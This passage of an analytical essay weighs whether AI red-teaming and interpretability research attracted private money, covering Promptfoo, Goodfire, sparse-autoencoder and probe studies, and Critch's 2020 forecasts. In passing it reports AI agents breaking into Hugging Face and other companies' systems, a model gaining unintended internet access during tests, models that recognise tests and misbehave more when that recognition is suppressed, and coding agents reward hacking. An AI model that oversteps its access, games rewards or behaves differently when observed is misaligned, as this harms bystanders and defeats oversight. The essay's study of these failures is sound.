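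For a funder, the more important limit is that the duty falls on a small number of model developers, and the leading ones were red-teaming three years before it applied. They can also do the work themselves, since the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows internal as well as independent external testing. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website isn't the provider of a general-purpose model, so this duty doesn't explain why the bank would buy red-teaming software. Companies do sometimes spend in anticipation of a law, though, and investors may have had Europe in mind in July 2025. The duty's main effect may be to stop a developer from dropping tests when a rival is about to launch.

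### What the specialist firms sell

Promptfoo's history shows where the demand came from. Its co-founder Ian Webster had led language-model engineering at the chat platform Discord, where his team shipped AI products to 200 million users. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he noticed that the available security tools dated from a different era of software. He and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024. Insight Partners led a July 2025 investment in the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI's Promptfoo Deal Plugs Agentic AI Testing Gap* reports that by March 2026 it had raised $23 million and had just over 20 employees. OpenAI then agreed to buy it for an undisclosed price, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026), and planned to build its technology into Frontier,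 a platform on which businesses create and manage AI agents.

Other companies have bought testing firms. In 2024 the security company Protect AI acquired SydeLabs, which automates simulated attacks on generative AI (KMWorld, *Protect AI acquires SydeLabs, forwarding comprehensive security for GenAI and LLMs*). Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, announced in December 2025 that it had bought Chatterbox Labs for its safety tests and guardrails (filters that block unwanted inputs and outputs). SecurityWeek counted 13 cybersecurity deals involving AI companies in 2025, up from eight in 2024. Those 13 were about 3% of the 426 deals it tracked, and some may not have involved testing.

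The figures are easy to inflate. According to OpenAI's announcement, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 use Promptfoo, which would be more than 125 companies, but The Next Web gives the number as "30-plus". Promptfoo also offers an open-source version, so its users aren't necessarily paying customers. The term "red-teaming" also covers different kinds of work. The CyberWire reports that Armadin, an "AI-powered red teaming" startup, launched with $190 million, but Armadin appears to use AI to attack a client's ordinary computer systems, which has little to do with testing how an AI system misbehaves. Adding its funding to Promptfoo's would make investment in AI testing look about nine times as large.

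These tools let buyers check an application for particular weaknesses before customers or attackers find them. SC Media's *OpenAI acquires AI security testing startup Promptfoo* lists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, leaks of confidential data, and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safety training. Buyers also get documentation from the tools, and OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), mentions the need for clear records to support oversight and accountability.

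Companies may value the paperwork from red-teaming as much as the flaws it finds. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that red-teaming reassures the public, governments and investors, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asks in its subtitle whether the practice is "security theater". Outsiders can't easily tell, because most organisations have strong reasons not to share what their red teams find, as Ganguli and colleagues point out. A growing market shows that businesses value the service, but it doesn't show how much safer the service makes them.

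### How much of this is alignment research

The methods overlap a good deal. A researcher who learns how people get a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions also learns something about how they might get a more dangerous model to help with a weapon. Automation developed for one purpose can serve the other. Microsoft gives away PyRIT, the software its own team uses.

The questions are different, though. A bank wants to know whether its chatbot will reveal account details or insult a customer. Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a network, and tests for misalignment check whether it would pursue aims its developer never intended. The bank didn't train the model and usually can't retrain it, so if the bank learned that the model had a hidden tendency to deceive, it could do little except change supplier.

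In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms that red-team other companies' systems described their work in similarly practical terms, as simulating attackers to find technical risks. Microsoft's own team tests for a wider range of risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it once connected a language model to speech software to see whether the model could run scams automatically.

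Crowdworkers are also poor judges of the worst dangers. Ganguli and colleagues couldn't tell whether their crowdworkers had the expertise to assess instructions for making a bomb, and they found no attempts that targeted the model's ability to write code. That gap looks much more serious now that models have broken into real companies' systems. Filling the gap takes specialists and access to the strongest models, and the likely customers are the few developers that train those models.

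Some AI companies do pay outside testers. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) names Irregular as Anthropic's partner for the cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration gave Claude real internet access. But a market with so few buyers is fragile. The buyers are also paying for a verdict on their own products, which, as Delaney and colleagues warn, can favour testers whose tests are easy to pass. European law may do more than customer demand to make companies pay for testing. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, providers of the most advanced models must address risks including AI acting outside human control.

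A prediction that red-teaming would attract private money would therefore have been correct. But funders who stopped supporting tests for misalignment because of it could have made a serious mistake, since most of the visible money is spent on other work.

### What a funder could have inferred in 2018

A funder who studied penetration testing in 2018 would have found that organisations had been paying outsiders to attack their computers since at least the 1990s. The same reasons plainly applied to AI. Businesses would be running software they couldn't fully inspect, some users would try to abuse it, and failures would be public, as had already happened with Tay. Microsoft apparently found the analogy persuasive, since it extended its own security testing to AI that year.

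Few people in AI foresaw the market for red-teaming, which suggests that it was hard to predict. Majumdar and colleagues say that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, not many people in the field knew about red-teaming unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Promptfoo's founder noticed the gap in the market while shipping AI products to millions of people, which hardly anyone could have done in 2018. Analogies are also easy to find. A funder could have compared interpretability to debugging, which every software company does, and concluded that interpretability would soon pay for itself. Unless she could tell good analogies from bad ones in advance, the success of the red-teaming analogy is weak evidence that she could have relied on it.

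The analogy seems to have identified the right buyers, businesses that put other people's software in front of their own customers. It did not indicate when they would appear, and Promptfoo was founded eight years after Tay. It was also not a good guide to which research would be useful, so a funder could have predicted the market correctly and still paid for the wrong research. Much of the academic work on attacking machine-learning systems used complex mathematical optimisation to find inputs that would fool a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study finding that real attackers mostly use far simpler methods, and say that basic techniques often worked just as well in their own operations.

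Timing also weakens the case for an early grant. A method for testing chatbots that was ready in 2018 would have had few chatbots to test for several years, and by the autumn of 2022 DeepMind and Anthropic had published their own methods. Even with a perfect forecast, the funder would have had little reason to pay for ordinary chatbot red-teaming that early. Tests for misalignment were a better use of her money, since no client of a penetration-testing firm was asking for anything like them.

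## Interpretability and what its investors are paying for

In February 2026 investors valued Goodfire, a startup that specialises in interpretability, at $1.25 billion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to have had little to do with this investment, because it created demand for a different kind of interpretability. But in 2016, when the European Union had just adopted the GDPR, a funder could have cited it as a reason to expect companies to pay for interpretability. Two Oxford researchers argued that it would give people a right to an explanation when an algorithm made an important decision about them.

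### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

If a bank's model turns down a loan and the applicant wants to know which facts counted against her, the bank can often work that out without looking inside the model. LIME, a popular tool from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that, for applicants much like this one, income mattered a lot and age hardly at all.

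Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's internal computation. Researchers can see every number in a network, but making sense of them is difficult. As the network processes a text, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called its activation. Researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They came to believe that combinations of neurons stand for concepts, and they call such a combination a feature. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", neurons 1 and 3 "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 "bread". A thousand neurons make almost half a million pairs, so a network could hold far more features than neurons.

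To find the features, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Training minimises

error in the rebuilt activations + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. People, or another AI model, then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it stands for. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. That is its main attraction for safety, since it might turn up a dangerous one that nobody suspected.

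A linear probe is much cruder. A researcher collects examples of something she already wants to detect, such as prompts with harmful intent, along with harmless prompts for comparison. She then finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. This sum serves as a detector for one concept and takes little compute to run.

### The right to explanation

In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) expected the GDPR to cause industry serious difficulty when it took effect in 2018. They also saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that people could explain. They predicted a need and when it would arise, but not what companies would pay for.

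Lawyers soon disputed Goodman and Flaxman's claim that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in a recital, which isn't binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court decided that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the credit firm had used the data. The ruling came nearly nine years after Goodman and Flaxman's paper, and it showed that they were closer to the truth than their critics allowed.

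The court added that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be an adequate explanation. A complete map of a network's computation would presumably fail for the same reason. The customer needs a short account of which facts mattered, and black-box tools can often supply one. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had already shown how in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A bank could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000.

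DARPA, the US military's research agency, was another early source of demand. In 2017 it began a four-year programme on explainable AI, meant to help people who use AI systems judge when to trust them. Some of the money went to researchers who looked inside networks, in work close in spirit to mechanistic interpretability. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, credit the programme with supporting their work at MIT. They found groups of neurons that drew trees in an image generator's pictures, and could remove the trees by switching those neurons off.

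The companies that followed mostly sold decision explanations. Fiddler (founded in 2018) and Truera (founded in 2019) offered businesses software for monitoring their models and explaining the outputs. Snowflake, a data company, bought Truera in 2024. The clearest connection to mechanistic work is an investor, Lightspeed Venture Partners, which backed Fiddler in 2019 and led Goodfire's first round in 2024. However, Goodfire did not mention regulation when it announced that round or the $150 million it raised in 2026.

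The market for explainable AI is easily confused with the market for mechanistic interpretability. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, placed Goodfire in an "explainable AI" market worth roughly $10 billion in 2025 and cited European law as a source of demand. That category covers explanation software in general, so its size is weak evidence of what anyone would pay for mechanistic work.

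### From Anthropic's laboratory to a product

Companies paid for mechanistic interpretability long before anyone could sell it. Chris Olah, who did much to found the field, worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which has had an interpretability team since it began. The company's first large funding round, of $124 million, was unusual in that its private investors included philanthropists. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime donor to AI safety, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, also invested.

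Open Philanthropy called for grant proposals in interpretability in the same year. It wanted researchers to work towards reverse-engineering trained networks well enough for auditors to catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. That goal was a reason to care about the most capable models, including ones that didn't exist yet, whether or not the research would improve a product.

Anthropic's team showed in 2023 that a sparse autoencoder could extract understandable features from a tiny model with a layer of 512 neurons. In May 2024 the team did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found millions of features. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

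Goodfire started a month later. Two of its founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from a recruiting startup, and the third, Tom McGrath, had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Contrary Research quotes a December 2023 post in which Ho argued that safety companies could grow faster than nonprofits and draw on "a different pool of resources". His motive resembled a charitable funder's, but he needed customers. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) promised developers better debugging, more precise control over a model's output and less need for expensive retraining. Lightspeed's partner expected the tools to become a basic building block for AI developers.

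The first product, Ember, appeared that December. It let customers search for features in two of Meta's open Llama models and turn them up or down. They could make a model more concise, for instance, or suppress its information about celebrities. Contrary Research lists three early users: the Japanese company Rakuten, the safety evaluator Apollo Research and the red-teaming startup Haize Labs.

Judging by Ember's prices, this business was small. Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, and limited each organisation to 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer who used the larger model at that limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed twenty such customers to earn $1 million. Some customers may have negotiated higher limits, but investors can't have been valuing the company on Ember's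 sales.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Ember relied on sparse autoencoders, and by early 2025 researchers had begun to doubt that they were much use. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing them on a practical problem, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, many of which contained jailbreaks. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on new ones. They expected a detector that used a few understandable features to work better on new jailbreaks, because it would be less likely to have learned accidental patterns in the training examples.

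Detectors built on the autoencoder's features did worse than ordinary linear probes, which were nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar jailbreaks but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information needed for detection.

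Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion across a much larger collection of detection tasks. Even under conditions that ought to have favoured the autoencoder, such as scarce or mislabelled examples, a standard statistical method did better on average. Two of the DeepMind researchers also worked on this study, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. But the team had badly wanted the autoencoders to win. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall being repeatedly misled at first by promising results that disappeared when they compared the autoencoders with a strong alternative.

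Both tests favour probes, because the researchers knew what they wanted to detect and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder is supposed to help most when nobody knows what to look for. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested this more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), using artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may differ from artificial data, but this is a bad result for a technique meant to find features nobody expected.

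Google DeepMind's team had named larger autoencoders and a better scientific understanding of them as its two main goals, but later gave both a lower priority. By the end of 2025, it had also shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards using whatever methods would solve a particular safety problem.

Interpretability still had a practical use. DeepMind had just found that linear probes, which also read a model's internal workings, worked extremely well. But the finding was awkward for specialist firms, because anyone with access to a model and some labelled examples can train a probe. A firm that sells probes has to offer something more, such as skill, speed or software that works on very large models.

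### Amodei's argument and Goodfire's larger rounds

Goodfire raised $50 million a few weeks after DeepMind's report, at a valuation Contrary Research puts at $200 million. The negotiations may well have ended before the report appeared, so investors didn't necessarily read it and decide to ignore it. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), an investor at Menlo Ventures, which led the round, said Goodfire would help businesses "understand, guide, and control" their AI systems. Anthropic also invested, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described interpretability as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

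Anthropic invested only $1 million, about 2% of the round. An investment that small doesn't show that Anthropic expected a large private return, though it may have impressed other investors.

Amodei made a more commercial argument that same month in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He said that companies avoid using AI where a few mistakes could be very damaging, and that the law sometimes rules out unexplainable models altogether, as with mortgage decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that highly value explanations, and he encouraged rival companies to invest more in it too.

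This repeats the 2016 prediction, except that Amodei expected mechanistic research to supply the explanations. He could be right about large language models. A model can give a fluent reason for a decision that has little to do with how it made the decision, and a check of its internals might expose that. But a lender can often avoid the problem by using a simpler model, or by limiting the language model to reading documents. A purely commercial motive also doesn't easily explain Amodei's appeal to rivals, since a company confident of an exclusive advantage would have little reason to urge competitors to catch up. His essay is mostly about safety, and the commercial argument looks like an attempt to recruit companies that might not otherwise care.

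In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million, bringing its total to about $207 million. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two uses for the company's platform. One is designing models, which includes changing their behaviour during training and monitoring them afterwards. Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements). The other is extracting scientific knowledge from models that have found patterns human experts have missed.

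SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names the healthcare startup Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers. Goodfire found that Prima Mente's model for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which the scientific literature hadn't linked to the disease. A company could have good reason to pay for this kind of work even though it isn't alignment research.

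Goodfire also names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that built a DNA model, but calls them partners. A partner may be paying full price, getting free help or sharing the costs of a research project. The announcement gives no revenue figure. Goodfire's current product, Silico, is for organisations that train or adapt their own models, according to its *Build AI models the way you write software*. That is a much narrower group than the businesses that buy red-teaming tools for their website chatbots.

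The investors' reasons had broadened by this time. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), whose text gives the correct figure of $150 million, quotes a partner at B Capital, the lead investor. He had been an executive at Weights & Biases, a company that helps developers track their experiments, and had watched thousands of teams struggle to understand why their models behaved as they did. Glein, Tu and Sirenko of DFJ Growth, another investor, cited the Alzheimer's finding and work on tuning models for financial services.

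Most of the private investment in specialist firms seems to have gone to Goodfire. Among the competitors that Contrary Research listed in 2025, Tilde had raised $8 million and Wisent at most £500,000. Goodfire's valuation may be a poor guide to the value of the whole field, since much of it may reflect the reputations of a few researchers.

### Practical use in 2026

The best evidence of product use comes from probes, the simplest technique. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reported that the research had helped the company deploy probes against misuse in the public version of Gemini. Companies also use mechanistic methods in testing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal signs that the model recognised artificial tests. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.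 Such results affect whether a company can trust its own safety tests, although customers may never notice.

Goodfire has moved in the same direction. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at the task. Its researchers built probes that detect the cheating as it happens. A developer whose agents cheat on coding tasks has an ordinary commercial reason to want such a detector, which is also useful for alignment.

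OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months before Goodfire published this work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke repeatedly with Goodfire as staff tried to understand that summer's breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of the reporting, adds that an OpenAI executive proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

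Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most of the field had believed. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If he is right, researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly to solve a problem they had misdiagnosed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at DeepMind, warns that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless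 might contribute to something dangerous in combination with others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 70% and 1.7% figures aren't directly comparable.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations working inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and look for problems that existing checks might miss. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, since Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI was responding partly to the breaches, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it had also promised independent assessments under an accord with the White House.

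### What the money is for

All four commercial outcomes have occurred to some degree, but the evidence for them is uneven. Internal funding is the oldest and best established, and it began at companies whose researchers and backers often cared about safety for its own sake. Investment has certainly occurred too, though it is heavily concentrated. Probes are used in products, but product use is much harder to demonstrate for the ambitious project of reverse-engineering a whole network. Goodfire has made at least one sale, but without revenue figures, outsiders cannot tell whether its sales would support the research.

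Early funders and later investors shared a broad concern that people were building systems they didn't understand, but they differed over which consequences mattered. Open Philanthropy wanted auditors to find dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Goodfire's investors mostly talk about better control, easier debugging and scientific discoveries, which a customer can pay for and assess within a year or two. A bank, for example, can measure whether its model makes fewer mistakes much more easily than whether an auditor has missed a hidden danger.

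Commercial and safety motives overlap at Goodfire. Juniper Ventures, a fund that specialises in AI safety, invested in both the company's first funding round and its $150 million round, and the founders gave safety as a reason for starting the company. Commercial work can also pay for skills and software that safety researchers need. But a company under pressure to grow will tend to work on what its customers want, and Goodfire's customers can now ask for help with biology, robotics and finance as well as alignment.

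OpenAI's work comes closest to what the early funders wanted, because it involves looking for unexpected problems inside some of the most capable models during training. It came five years after Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, and only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Goodfire turned down more than $5 billion partly because it hoped to sell its technology to other AI developers. Only a handful of them train the most capable models, and most of that handful already employ interpretability researchers.

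## A 2020 forecast of ten research areas, checked against 2026

In November 2020, two years before ChatGPT and more than three years before Goodfire existed, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. It covered ten areas, including preference learning and interpretability, and was written for researchers who wanted to lower the risk that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. Critch scored each area out of ten for how much it would help, how much a researcher would learn from it, and how neglected it was. He scored neglect for 2015 and 2020, and forecast it for 2030.

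| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) | Forecast fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
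| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

### What the scores measure

Critch called his scores "entirely subjective". By neglect he meant how much technical progress an area had made relative to how much he thought it needed. One way to make that exact is

neglect = 10 × (1 − progress made / progress needed)

An area that has made 30 of the 100 units of progress it needs scores 7. If researchers double their progress to 60 while more powerful AI doubles the need to 200, the area still scores 7. So companies can invest heavily in an area without changing its score. Academics could also complete the necessary work in an area without any company funding it.

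The forecast also has about four years left to run. If the scores changed at a steady rate, interpretability would now be at about 3.6 and agent foundations at about 7.4, but nobody can assign a subjective score that precisely.

Critch's written reasons make a better forecast than his numbers, because in several of them he identifies who would want the work and why. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is useful for checking these reasons. It sorts a year's research into more than 70 agendas and, for many of them, lists funders and estimates staff numbers. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used public information, so they will have missed work that companies kept private.

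### Robustness and preference learning

Robustness research tries to keep a system working when conditions differ from those in its training. Critch expected companies to keep paying for it because they can't release AI products that break in new conditions. They have done so. For example, the Shallow Review estimates that more than 100 people, with funding from most of the big laboratories, work on safeguards that block jailbreaks and other attacks while a model is running.

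That spending hasn't solved the problem. *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) lists 21 areas in which Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research, and "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment" is among its favourites. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, evidently didn't think it could leave jailbreaks to companies. Many jailbreaks work because they look unlike anything in the model's safety training, which makes them partly a robustness problem.

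Critch based his forecast for preference learning on the advertising industry's constant need to know what people want. He was right about the area but wrong about the industry, since chatbot developers made RLHF a commercial technique. Elsewhere in the post, he said the most likely uses of preference learning included modelling consumers well enough to make products they want to use, which fits ChatGPT much better. His most impressive remark was an aside in which he worried that preference learning and alignment would take off in the 2020s and 2030s, a feeling he compared to one he had about deep learning in 2011.

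The score would have misled a funder, though. A score of 1 in 2020 meant that preference learning had already made nearly all the progress it needed, but InstructGPT was still more than a year away. The work was evidently unfinished even in 2025, since companies still kept many people on it. Arb Research put the number working on "iterative alignment", which includes preference learning and other ways of adjusting a model's outputs, at over 500 that year.

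### Interpretability

Critch forecast that interpretability would fall from 6 to 2, tied for the largest drop in his table. He expected companies to find that they could develop products faster if their developers understood the systems better. He thought interpretability would become "a crucial bottleneck" for many companies.

The area has grown. The Shallow Review lists about 200 papers on models' internal workings under 14 headings. The largest heading, with 44 papers, covers sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and the review gives its funders as "everyone, roughly". Venture capitalists have also invested in the area, mostly in Goodfire.

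But interpretability hasn't been a bottleneck to making better products. Companies got from GPT-3 to the models of 2026 while understanding very little of what went on inside them.

The milder part of Critch's reason is better supported. Goodfire's investors talk about debugging and control, and a detector that catches a coding agent cheating would save developers time. But the best-documented uses, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are for safety. The Shallow Review's entry on pragmatic interpretability describes research shifting similarly, towards lightweight tools for concrete safety problems. A funder relying on Critch's reason would have expected ordinary product teams to be the main users, but so far safety teams have been at least as important.

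She might also have funded the wrong kind of interpretability, one that investors ignored, even though the forecast that interpretability would draw private money was correct. Critch favoured a strict definition, which he associated with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, under which a system is interpretable only if people can follow its reasoning without further engineering work. Rudin co-wrote four of the seven papers he recommended. One presents a stroke-prediction model built from simple rules, and another argues that people should stop trying to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Only one of the seven, by Chris Olah and colleagues, closely resembles the work that later attracted investors. That work, mechanistic interpretability, studies systems that aren't interpretable in Rudin's sense.

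A score of 2 by 2030 looks optimistic as a measure of progress because of the poor results for sparse autoencoders. Nick Cammarata's work on single neurons would improve the outlook if it holds up and extends to much larger models.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the search for basic definitions and theorems about agents, which are things that pursue goals and make decisions. It draws on decision theory and game theory. Critch helped produce one of its results, logical induction, which is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

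Critch argued for the field with a calculation. Suppose that people hand a task to an AI system a million times. To be even 55% sure that none of these occasions leads to catastrophe, they need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one, because

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

The calculation treats the occasions as independent, which they wouldn't be if the systems shared a flaw. Still, it shows why someone worried about extinction would want a deeper understanding of agents than a company needs to sell a chatbot. The area's product closeness is extremely low.

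Critch gave agent foundations the highest neglect score of the ten areas in all three years. He thought that about half of the world's progress in the area came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, and he didn't expect universities to take up much of the work.

MIRI's commitment was already weaker than that share suggests. It had focused on agent foundations from 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 it concentrated on more engineering-heavy research. MIRI (2024) described this history in a strategy update that made policy and communications its top focus. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team was leaving. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team inside MIRI, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI considered keeping the researchers as an independent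 group under its legal umbrella, with separate funding, but decided against it. That August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured money to continue. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI introduced a daily commentary on AI news for the general public.

The research has survived on small amounts of charitable and government money. The Shallow Review lists ten papers from 2025 under agent foundations and more under related headings. It estimates that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two agents to be aligned. Their funders are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies (the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute).

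Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records a 2025 grant of $79,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to a project of the Agent Foundations Field Network. Jaan Tallinn provided the money. He had also led Anthropic's first large funding round, which, unlike the grant, offered him a stake in a business.

Critch was right that agent foundations would remain neglected. He had also noticed that the field was fragile because half its progress came from one charity, which could change its priorities. But he expected neglect to ease slightly, from 8 to 7, which is doubtful now that the field has lost its main institution. MIRI said it stopped working on agent foundations because it thought powerful AI would arrive too soon for the research to help, a reason unrelated to commercial demand.

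The same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. One commenter on MIRI's announcement wanted the theory to be ready for a period when AI systems could help with the research. If that help arrives before the danger does, spending a few hundred thousand dollars to keep the researchers together could be a bargain, but no company has an obvious reason to do so.

### Side-effect minimisation

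Researchers on side effects wanted a general way to stop an AI system from doing damage that its instructions didn't mention. A robot that someone tells to fetch a cup shouldn't knock over a vase on the way. Listing every such mistake in advance is hopeless, so researchers tried subtracting a general penalty from the system's reward:

adjusted reward = reward for the task − λ × (impact on the surroundings)

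Impact is hard to define. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind measured it by which situations the system had put out of reach, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Breaking the vase therefore counts as a large impact because nobody can undo it, while moving a chair counts as a small one because the robot can move it back.

Critch expected this work to remain neglected because courts can most easily punish harm when one party is responsible. When several companies' systems interact and harm a bystander, it may be impossible to say who was at fault. Companies would therefore fix the accidents and one-sided harms for which they could be held liable, and neglect harms for which responsibility is shared among several companies.

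He correctly forecast continued neglect, and may have understated it. None of the more than 70 agendas in the Shallow Review is about side effects. The closest is "mild optimisation", in which researchers try to get AI to settle for a good enough result. It has four papers and support from Google DeepMind.

His reason is harder to credit. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was plainly a side effect, because OpenAI's agents harmed a bystander while working on something else. One company was clearly responsible, and pressure followed quickly, as Critch would have predicted. But OpenAI responded by bringing in outside analysts and interpretability researchers, and there has been no visible revival of impact penalties.

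A technical explanation seems more likely. Calculating which situations an agent can still reach is feasible in a small simulated world but close to impossible when the agent is acting on the internet. Developers of language models found it easier to train a model on people's judgements of when it had gone too far. If that is what happened, preference learning took over much of the work of limiting side effects, and a grant to continue the older methods might have achieved very little. Critch considered how the law would affect demand for side-effect research, but not whether another area on his list might replace it.

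### The other five areas

Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems to interact, has the boldest forecast in the table, from 4 to 0. Critch expected it to become more popular for generating training challenges, and expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of interacting machines. Businesses now run large numbers of AI agents, but the Shallow Review estimates that only about 10 people work on the theory of aligning multiple AIs and 10 to 15 on tools for it, with funding largely from charities. Companies may be paying for agents that work together while spending little on research into how such groups fail.

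Computational social choice studies algorithms for group decisions, such as voting systems. Critch expected demand to grow as technology companies came under pressure to make decisions on behalf of whole societies. The area is still tiny. The two closest agendas in the review, on aligning AI with many people's values or with a social contract, each have 15 people or fewer, though Google DeepMind is among the funders of both.

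Fairness already had plenty of attention in 2020, and Critch expected the enthusiasm to continue. He didn't foresee that companies would later cut some of their fairness teams. His forecast for human-robot interaction is close to untestable, because he scored the area's neglect against his hope that nearly all AI researchers would move into it. He said he would have scored it one point lower in each year by a more ordinary standard.

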